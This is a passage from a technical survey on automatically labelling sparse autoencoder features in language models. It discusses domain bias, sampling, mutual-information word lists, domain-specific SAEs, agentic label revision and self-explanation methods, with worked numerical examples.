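Random sampling within each domain gives the explainer an equal number of snippets from all three, but nearly a third of them no longer show the pattern clearly. Climate adds the most noise, because the feature has no strong activations there and only 56% of the texts contain a clear comparison. Taking the four strongest snippets from each domain keeps the balance and loses only about one clear example. This seems the best of the four choices, though it would miss any meaning that appears only at weak activations.

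An explainer that tries to cover the unclear snippets might replace the biased label with a very vague one, such as "reports containing figures", and get a higher score. Suppose a scorer with that label accepts 95% of activating texts and 30% of random inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.825, slightly above the 0.81 for "sports records" on a random sample of activating texts. But the vague label is much less useful for finding texts that activate the feature. If the feature is active on one text in 1,000, only about one in 320 texts that fit the vague label will activate it, compared with one in 32 for "sports records".

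Fixed quotas can also make a correct label worse when a feature really is limited to sport, because the finance quota might then contain only accidental activations, such as a metaphor about a company "crossing the finish line". A minimum activation threshold would exclude them. An empty finance quota is evidence that the feature is limited to sport, as long as the corpus contains finance texts about records and the feature stayed inactive on them.

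Filling the quotas may take a lot of text. If a feature is active on one text in 1,000 and 15% of those texts are about climate, a pipeline must search about 27,000 texts on average to find four climate examples. With the same 15% share, a feature active on one text in a million would require about 27 million. Searching climate texts directly would reduce the total, but someone must first decide which domains to include.

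Balanced sampling across languages would not fix most of the failures Karne measured. A label such as "political leaders" does not mention English, so adding a Serbian example would leave it unchanged. If the feature is inactive on a Serbian sentence, that sentence will never appear among its activating examples. Karne's other suggestion, to flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, suits this problem better. New examples could still help where the label names the wrong concept, as with the "emergency preparedness" feature that was active on a sentence about prisoners' demands.

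### Choosing words by mutual information

Wu and colleagues describe almost the opposite problem, arguing that explanations based on the strongest snippets contain too much repeated wording and too little about the topic. They treat a text as a series of words generated by a slowly changing topic. A text of 500 words has one main topic but 500 positions where a local pattern, such as a stock phrase, can occur. An SAE reconstructs each token separately, so it encounters these patterns far more often than topics, and the strongest snippets tend to show them. They call this *frequency bias*.

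Their method does without snippets. It describes each feature with $M$ words from a fixed vocabulary $\mathcal V$, chosen to have high mutual information with the feature, meaning that knowing the words should reduce uncertainty about which feature they describe. For a feature with direction $W_c$, the chosen set is

$$I_c=\underset{\mathcal V'\subset\mathcal V,\ |\mathcal V'|=M}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{w\in\mathcal V'}p(w\mid W_c)\,\log p(W_c\mid w)$$

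with

$$p(w\mid W_c)=\frac{e^{\langle e_w,W_c\rangle}}{\sum_{w'\in\mathcal V}e^{\langle e_{w'},W_c\rangle}}\qquad p(W_c\mid w)=\frac{e^{\langle e_w,W_c\rangle}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\langle e_w,W_{c'}\rangle}}$$

Here $e_w$ is the word's output embedding, the vector that the subject model uses to score that word as the next token. The first probability is high if the feature's direction matches this word better than other words. The second is high if the word fits this feature better than the other features in the dictionary, so it is low for words that fit every feature equally well.

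Taken literally, the formula would choose the wrong words. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the highest possible term is zero, and unrelated words come closest to it. A related word with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 contributes −0.007, while an unrelated one with 0.00000001 and 0.00001 contributes about −0.0000001. The published word lists are not random, so the experiments presumably used a variant, such as one that rescales the first probabilities to sum to 1 within the chosen set.

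Wu and colleagues tested the method on an SAE with 65,536 features from layer 8 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained the SAE on 113 million tokens of instructions and conversations and set aside another 12 million for validation. Their method chose ten words per feature. One alternative used the five strongest spans from the validation texts, of at most ten tokens each, and another used N2G to mask the less important words in such spans. A model from the GPT-4o family summarised each set of words or spans, then rated in a separate session how relevant the summary was to them. The table shows how often it gave one of the top two of four ratings.

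| Evidence | Features active in the validation texts | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by mutual information | 67.39% | 66.98% |
| Strongest spans | 59.16% | 23.17% |
| Spans masked by N2G | 38.79% | 15.13% |

Most of the large gap in the last column comes from missing evidence. The figures imply that only about 39% of features were active in the validation texts, so the two span-based methods had no evidence for the rest. Among active features, the advantage over the strongest spans is 8 percentage points. The ten-token limit may account for some of that, because such a short span often gives no clue to the topic.

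The test also doesn't check whether a summary describes what activates the feature, which matters most for a label. The judge compared each summary only with the list of words it was based on, so a summary of a coherent list could earn a high rating even if the feature is active on something else. This could happen because the words come from the model's output vocabulary, and the tokens a feature promotes often differ from those that activate it.

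One feature's words were "commonly", "impact", "cater", "widely", "normally", "gallery", "judge", "pros", "independent" and "accurately". The summary was "Art evaluation and critique", and the judge gave it the highest rating. Only "gallery" clearly relates to art, so that one conspicuous word seems to have determined the label's subject.

By contrast, Wu and colleagues give a label about repetition of the word "again" as an example of a superficial explanation. The feature's five text spans mention compelling content, a school, a technology segment, a ceiling and a valley. If the feature responds to "again" in all of them, the label is correct and has no domain bias. Wu and colleagues prefer topics because they want to use features to steer a model's behaviour, and topics may well be better for that purpose. But when a label is used to predict where a feature is active, a preference for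 topics could do harm by replacing "comparisons with an earlier record" with "sport".

### Limiting the claim to one field

Researchers can instead keep the narrow evidence and limit where each label applies, by relabeling the same features for each dataset. Jiang and colleagues did this with their toolkit, and the new labels improved searches on collections similar to those used to write them. A hospital that studies only its own records doesn't need labels that also work on other kinds of text.

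A label should state the concept separately from the domain of the text used as evidence, as in "Mentions of an image; tested on medical text". The label "Medical images" implies that the feature activates only in medical contexts, which medical texts alone cannot establish.

Researchers can also train the SAE itself on one field. O'Neill and colleagues did this for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, or roughly 50 million tokens. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance in the model's activations than the general-purpose ones from Google's Gemma Scope. An SAE has a fixed number of features and, when trained on general text, uses most of them for common patterns, so training it only on medical text lets it represent rarer medical concepts.

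GPT-4o mini labelled each feature from 40 snippets spread across activation levels, and a scorer tested each label on 50 others. For the medical SAE, O'Neill and colleagues present labels such as "Infectious Mononucleosis" and "Femur in Orthopedic Injuries", each with an F1 of 1.00, and "Taste Sensations", with 0.94. Labels for the general SAE included "The term 'often'" and "Articles 'a' and 'an'", which scored 0.98 and 0.94. The scores are similar for both SAEs, so in these examples the medical SAE's advantage is that it has more clinical concepts to label.

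All the snippets came from medical text, including those for the general SAE. One of the general SAE's features was labeled "Image and Imaging in Medical Contexts" and had an F1 of 0.91. Because that SAE was trained on general text, the feature could easily be active on images in photography and film as well, and the evaluation would not reveal it. The feature labeled "Femur in Orthopedic Injuries" might likewise be active on archaeological text, even though it comes from the medical SAE, because training an SAE on one field does not stop its features from being active elsewhere.

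Even "medical" may be too broad a description of the evidence. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of multiple-choice questions for medical entrance exams. A label that works on these might fail on a nurse's notes. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) show how a narrow sample can cause problems even within one subject. They specialised a general SAE in physics and tested it on two kinds of physics text: research papers from the same source as their small starting sample, and a separate set of instructions and answers. Training repeatedly on the starting sample improved results on the papers but worsened them on the instructions. The SAE had apparently learned the format of the papers along with the physics. Training on related passages, found by using the sample to search a large web corpus, worked better, particularly when the search compared meanings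 instead of matching keywords.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, add a field to an existing SAE without changing its features. As in the earlier experiment with mathematics textbooks, a second SAE learns only the error $e$ that the general SAE leaves on text from the new field:

$$e=x-\hat x,\qquad x\approx\hat x+\hat e$$

The second SAE has 1,024 features, of which about five are active on each token in its field. The table shows the share of variance explained for Qwen-2.5-7B.

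| Text | General SAE | With the added SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

On general text, the variance explained changed by less than 1%. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates let it explain more of the variance in those debates (0.850) but reduced the variance explained on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

The new chemistry features averaged 0.75 on detection and 0.68 on fuzzing, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for features of the general SAE. But Koriagin and colleagues tested the chemistry features on chemistry texts and the general ones on educational web pages. Chemistry texts may be easier to label, so the scores do not show that the new features are easier to interpret.

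The results on general text give a rough idea of how much the new features activate outside their field. Adding the chemistry SAE raised the average number of active features per token from 47 to 52 on chemistry but only from 50 to 51 on general text. For Russian and UN debates, the rounded average on general text did not change. Most of the added features therefore probably rarely activate outside their field, but an average over 1,024 features can hide exceptions. One added feature is labeled "Oxygen in chemical contexts". Running it on texts about diving, mountaineering and intensive care would test whether "chemical" belongs in the label.

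## Testing, revising and replacing labels

An explainer can revise its first label. For example, it could test the oxygen feature on texts about diving and delete "chemical" from the label if the feature is active there. Some methods automate this cycle of testing and rewriting. Others use a label format that separates the concept from limits such as "chemical", or write the label without using example texts.

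### Close negatives and labels made of components

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, try to correct labels that are too broad or that overlook a feature's other meanings. They use a similarity search to collect close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. They also divide each label into components instead of writing one phrase. They then refine the label with a tree search, which generates several revisions and continues from the better ones. The component format and the tree search both improved the labels, and the close negatives exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

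In a hypothetical round of revision, the label "sports records" has two components, a relation (a record) and a subject (sport). The similarity search returns "a record of 12 wins and 3 losses", which fits the label but does not activate the feature, so the explainer writes three revisions. Suppose the scorer accepts 95% of activating sports texts under every label except "match and race reports", under which it accepts all of them. Under the two labels that mention records in sport, it accepts 20% of activating finance texts and 10% of activating climate texts. It accepts 90% of both under "comparisons with an earlier record" and none of either under "match and race reports". The last column uses the earlier mix of 60% sport, 25% finance and 15% climate.

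| Label | Close negatives accepted | Balanced accuracy, activating texts from sport | Balanced accuracy, mixed activating texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sports records" | 40% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| "broken records in sport" | 10% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| "comparisons with an earlier record" | 10% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| "match and race reports" | 95% | 0.53 | 0.33 |

If all the activating texts come from sport, the search cannot choose between the two best revisions. The close negatives correct the relation but provide no evidence about the subject. A similarity search is unlikely to find that evidence either, because the sentences most similar to a race report are other race reports. The component format makes this easy to test, because a program can delete "sport", leave the relation unchanged and score both versions on activating texts from finance and climate.

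*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses close negatives, which are texts that activate a similar feature instead of the one being tested. These could come from another domain, so they might include a finance text that shows where the record feature stops responding.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test features identified by comparing reasoning with other text. They insert the cue words associated with such a feature into text that contains no reasoning, and use a language model to find counterexamples. None of the features they tested met their criteria for genuine reasoning. The label "reasoning" may therefore describe the kind of text in which those cue words are common.

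### Explainers that test their own hypotheses

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelling of a neuron among several agents. One reads the examples that activate the neuron most strongly and lists every pattern that might explain them. Another splits this list into single conditions, which a clustering step groups by meaning. A refinement agent then rewrites a label for each group about five times, guided by the scores of its earlier attempts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out text.

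The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 across four layers of each of three models. In layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.62. Neurons had about five groups on average in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in the other two models. The texts came from chatbot conversations and web pages, and there was no separate test on other domains. The method also uses each label to predict activations only within its own group. If the record neuron's sports and finance examples fall into different groups, "sports records" is a good label for one of them, and the method has no later step for finding what the groups have in common.

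*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests hypotheses about SAE and transcoder features on new texts. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples on Neuronpedia and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of which is about what should not activate the feature. To test each hypothesis, it writes a sentence and runs that sentence through the subject model. Depending on the feature's activation, it accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different sentence. The final label combines the accepted hypotheses.

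Han and colleagues compared these labels with ones that GPT-5 wrote by Neuronpedia's method, for ten features in each of four layers of three models. Averaged over the 12 layers, the share of newly written sentences that activated the feature strongly rose from 0.30 to 0.59, while the correlation between predicted and actual activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The larger gain on newly written sentences would be expected if many labels became narrower, since narrow labels do well on that test.

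The definition of a strong activation may add to this effect. A sentence counts as a success only if the feature's activation on it is at least half of the feature's highest activation in the ten examples. If the record feature activates at about 9 on sports sentences and 2 on finance sentences, every finance sentence fails, and "sports records" scores higher than the more general label.

Some of the labels state limits that the agent tested. One feature of Gemma 2 2B responds to code that stops two processes from using the same data at once. The agent tried "He turned the lock on the door", found no activation, and added to the label that everyday uses of "lock" leave the feature at its baseline. Another label covers "amnesty" as a common noun but excludes Amnesty International, so the agent considered a named entity and ruled it out. These checks go beyond the original examples, but the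 agent chooses them itself, so it might never try a finance report if all ten examples are about sport.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent checks domain coverage by testing how far its label generalises at the end of each run. The agent still scored slightly below the standard pipeline on 27 features, and labels written by human experts scored far lower.

| Author of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
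|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Standard pipeline | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts had tested prompts, steered the model and written labels with explicit boundaries. One of their labels, which covers "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59% on detection, while the pipeline's label for the same feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer is poor at applying labels with several qualifications. They judged the expert labels to be better by their own criteria, so the low scores may also reflect real faults in some of those labels.

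The scores discourage an agent from stating limits. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted their agent's instructions, it began to write like the standard pipeline, because that style scored well. In one run it reworded a label 45 times, seeking a 2% gain, without gathering new evidence. Each feature cost $0.39 to $1.70, about 2,000 to 8,500 times the $0.0002 per label ($200 per million) that Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing labels without tests. At that price, agents are better suited to the few features that matter to an audit than to a whole dictionary.

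### Several descriptions for one feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives each feature five descriptions. The method ranks 512-token excerpts by the feature's average activation and samples 1,000 evenly from the top 1%. A sentence embedder turns these into vectors, a clustering algorithm sorts them into five groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each group from its 20 most active excerpts. A score then measures how similar the five descriptions are, and low similarity suggests that the feature has several meanings.

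OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To test a description, the method has a language model write texts from it and compares the activations they produce with those from control texts. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85. The best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons reached 0.65, so part of the 0.85 comes from selecting the best of five. The average over all five was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for borrowed descriptions. All the examples came from C4, a collection of English web pages, and the test texts were based on the descriptions, so a description limited to one domain could pass.

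PRISM's sampling could still help with domain bias in SAE features. If the record feature is active on one excerpt in 1,000, only about 100 of the 1,000 sampled excerpts will activate it, and they will span its whole range of activations. On average, 60 will be about sport, 25 about finance and 15 about climate. Sentence embeddings group texts largely by subject, so the descriptions might include "sports records", "stock-market highs" and "record temperatures". Together, these show the range of subjects the feature covers more clearly than any one of them, although the 900 inactive excerpts could disrupt the clusters.

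A reader might then take the low similarity score between three descriptions as evidence that the feature has three meanings, when it has one meaning that occurs in three fields. Researchers could also prompt the explainer for a single label that fits all the groups and test whether it predicts activations as well as the separate descriptions do. If it does, they can keep the descriptions beneath it as a list of the domains where they have seen the feature respond.

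### A structured language for labels

*Semantic Regexes* replaces free prose with a small formal language, modelled on the search patterns that programmers use. A *symbol* matches an exact string. A *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, such as "color" and "coloring", and a *field* matches anything in a category, such as "red" and "blue". Patterns can follow one another, offer alternatives or include optional parts. A *context* restricts a pattern to a subject, so a colour term limited to politics matches "Green Party" but not "green apple".

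In this language, the biased label for the record feature might be

`@{:context sports:}([:field comparison with an earlier record:])`

The domain limit is now a separate part of the label, so a program can go through a dictionary, find every label that has one, remove the limit and test whether the shorter label matches more activating texts without also matching more inactive ones. With a prose label such as "sports records", someone must first decide whether "sports" is a limit or part of the concept.

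The experiments tested the labels' accuracy and length. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 features per layer from three SAEs, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma 2 2B, and scored the labels. The structured labels were about as accurate as prose labels on most measures. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for labels from a prompt based on one by Paulo and colleagues and 55 for labels from the older token and activation protocol.

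The explainer worked from each feature's ten strongest examples on Neuronpedia, so a context it adds can be as biased as a word in a prose label. A missing context is also ambiguous. It could mean that the examples came from many fields, or only that the explainer left the context out. To remove the ambiguity, the label would need to list the domains researchers had tested.

### Labels from effects and weights

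Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label a feature from its effect on the model's output. *VocabProj* gives the explainer the 50 tokens that the feature promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most. *TokenChange* amplifies the feature while the model runs on 32 random passages from the Pile, which do not have to activate the feature. It then ranks all tokens by the average change in their scores and gives the explainer the top 20 and the bottom 20. Ensembles combine these lists with the usual examples of text that activates the feature.

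Researchers tested automatically generated labels for about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts and had to pick the set that the model wrote with the labeled feature amplified.

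Labels based on activating examples did better on the input test, and labels based on a feature's effects did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of the labels from examples passed the input test, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74.0% for TokenChange. Ensembles usually did best. For Gemma 2, they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests. The input test, like generation scoring, can't detect when a label is too narrow.

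Gur-Arieh and colleagues noticed that labels based on a feature's effects were often more abstract versions of labels based on examples. This should help reduce domain bias. For instance, the record feature might promote "ever", "since" and "history", which belong to no particular field. A label that combines both kinds of evidence could also keep the domain separate from the concept. For the feature that promotes words about war in texts about business, such a label would be "promotes talk of war; active mainly in business texts".

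The output tokens a feature promotes can be names. For example, a feature that prepares the model to write a champion's name will promote athletes' names, and an explainer that sees this list could label the feature "sports stars". The list also reflects the subject model's training. If the model learned about records mostly from sports reports, the feature's direction may favour words from sport.

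Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do without both the corpus and the explainer. For each feature, they calculate two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

$$l_E=w_{enc}W_E^{\top}\qquad l_U=\mathrm{norm}(w_{dec})\,W_U$$

Here $w_{enc}$ and $w_{dec}$ are the feature's encoder and decoder directions, $W_E$ is the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ is the matrix that scores output tokens. Tokens with high values of $l_E$ should activate the feature, and the feature promotes tokens with high values of $l_U$. A feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and a few tokens dominate its scores.

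On average, 24% of features per layer in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three checks on the tokens they promote. These shares depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model. About half of that layer's features therefore pass each check, and 12.5% would pass all three if the checks were unrelated. The sorting seems sound, since a language model's judgements of which token lists were coherent largely agreed with it (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature that passed also changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable feature that failed.

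Some of these lists show that a feature covers several languages, which English snippets would miss. For example, one Gemma 2 9B feature promotes "your" along with equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. But the spelling check favours features tied to variants of one word, so the record feature might well fail because its concept can be phrased in many ways. A feature whose top ten tokens are all spellings of "London" would pass easily, even if "Paris" and "Madrid" come next. The list would then suggest that the feature represents the name "London" when it represents capital cities.

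### Labels read from the feature's direction

A language model can also describe one of its own features from the feature's direction. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) ask the subject model for the meaning of the word "X". As the model processes the question, they replace its activation at "X" with the feature's direction, multiplied by a scale. They generate 32 answers at different scales, because the answers contradict each other if the scale is too low and become generic if it is too high. They rank answers higher when the model's internal state resembles the feature and its prediction of the first word is confident.

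Using Llama 70B as the judge, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that these answers agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for about half of the features compared in layer 6 of Gemma 2B. They then checked 100 disagreements by hand. Under a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only Neuronpedia's label in 9. Under a stricter standard, the figures were 20 and 21. The Neuronpedia labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 had written them from a few of the strongest examples.

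The lenient standard helped because the method often conveys a meaning without identifying the word that activates the feature. For example, one feature is active on words that begin with "Char", but the model's answers included a gift, apparently from "charity", and something pleasant or charming. No snippet had suggested either subject, so the misleading label came from the model's own associations rather than from a corpus. A second prompt, which asks the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it, recovered the token in some cases.

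*SAEVerbalizer* trains a model for the task. It adds the feature's decoder direction $v$ to the activation $h_s$ at several positions in a fixed prompt:

$$h'_s=h_s+\alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\bar n$ is the average length of the original activation vectors and $\alpha$, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The layers after this point learn to write the feature's label. The training labels, up to 48,000 for each SAE, come from Neuronpedia.

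A judge compared the trained model's output for new features with their Neuronpedia labels. In layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, the two agreed for 52.3% of 1,000 features that met the standard for training data and 56.1% of 1,000 that met a stricter one. Agreement was less than 2% for the untrained model. It reached 80.5% for the trained model on 200 low-numbered features, which are prioritised when this type of SAE is trained. In layer 53, with half as much training data, agreement was only about 25% on the two larger sets. The trained model also worked on another SAE for the same layer, with 64.4% and 65.9% agreement on the equivalent larger sets.

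A model that never sees snippets can't copy "Redbubble" from them, as the explainer in the earlier experiment did. But its training labels come from each feature's strongest examples, and the filter that selects the labels does not remove domain bias. It keeps specific labels whose examples share a coherent pattern and consistently support the wording. If all the record feature's examples are about sport, the label "sports records" meets every condition.

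Training might still correct errors that are peculiar to one feature, because the model has to learn a rule that works for thousands of them. The model is more likely to learn a pattern found throughout the labels, such as naming the subject in which a feature usually appears. The evaluation could not detect this. If the model wrote "comparisons with an earlier record" and Neuronpedia had "sports records", the judge might mark the model's label wrong even though it was better. *SAEVerbalizer* warns that its outputs may inherit errors from the training labels.

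One published example looks like such an error. The feature is consistently most active on the token "lively", in texts about debates, music, places and atmospheres. Neuronpedia's label was "energetic social activities and atmospheres", and the trained model wrote "lively atmosphere". The new label identifies the word but still includes "atmosphere", which often appears with it. Another feature's label changed from "lasting, enduring, eternal states" to "forever", the token on which the feature is most active, so reading a feature's direction can also remove an unnecessary generalisation.

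*SAEExplainer* also gives its model the feature's direction, but trains it with activation scores as a reward. This checks labels against the feature rather than other labels. However, a reward for triggering the feature does not penalise a narrow label.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in 2026, don't use existing labels. One model, the *verbalizer*, describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The verbalizer therefore describes everything in an activation that helps reconstruct it, which is a drawback for labelling a single feature. For example, the activation at the word "broke" in a race report contains information about running, the athlete and the record. A good description may mention all three, but the record feature represents only the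 record.

Labelling a feature this way also requires choosing which activations to use. In the Redbubble experiment, they came from the feature's five strongest snippets, so those texts still determined the explainer's evidence even though it no longer received them. Including activations from finance and climate texts would address that problem, but would again require finding varied examples.

Generating texts from the direction avoids the search, and the texts can easily be checked by running them through the subject model. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this, their texts failed to activate 11% of the 512 features. With a prose description read from a direction, such a failure can't be detected until someone writes texts that fit the description and measures the activations.
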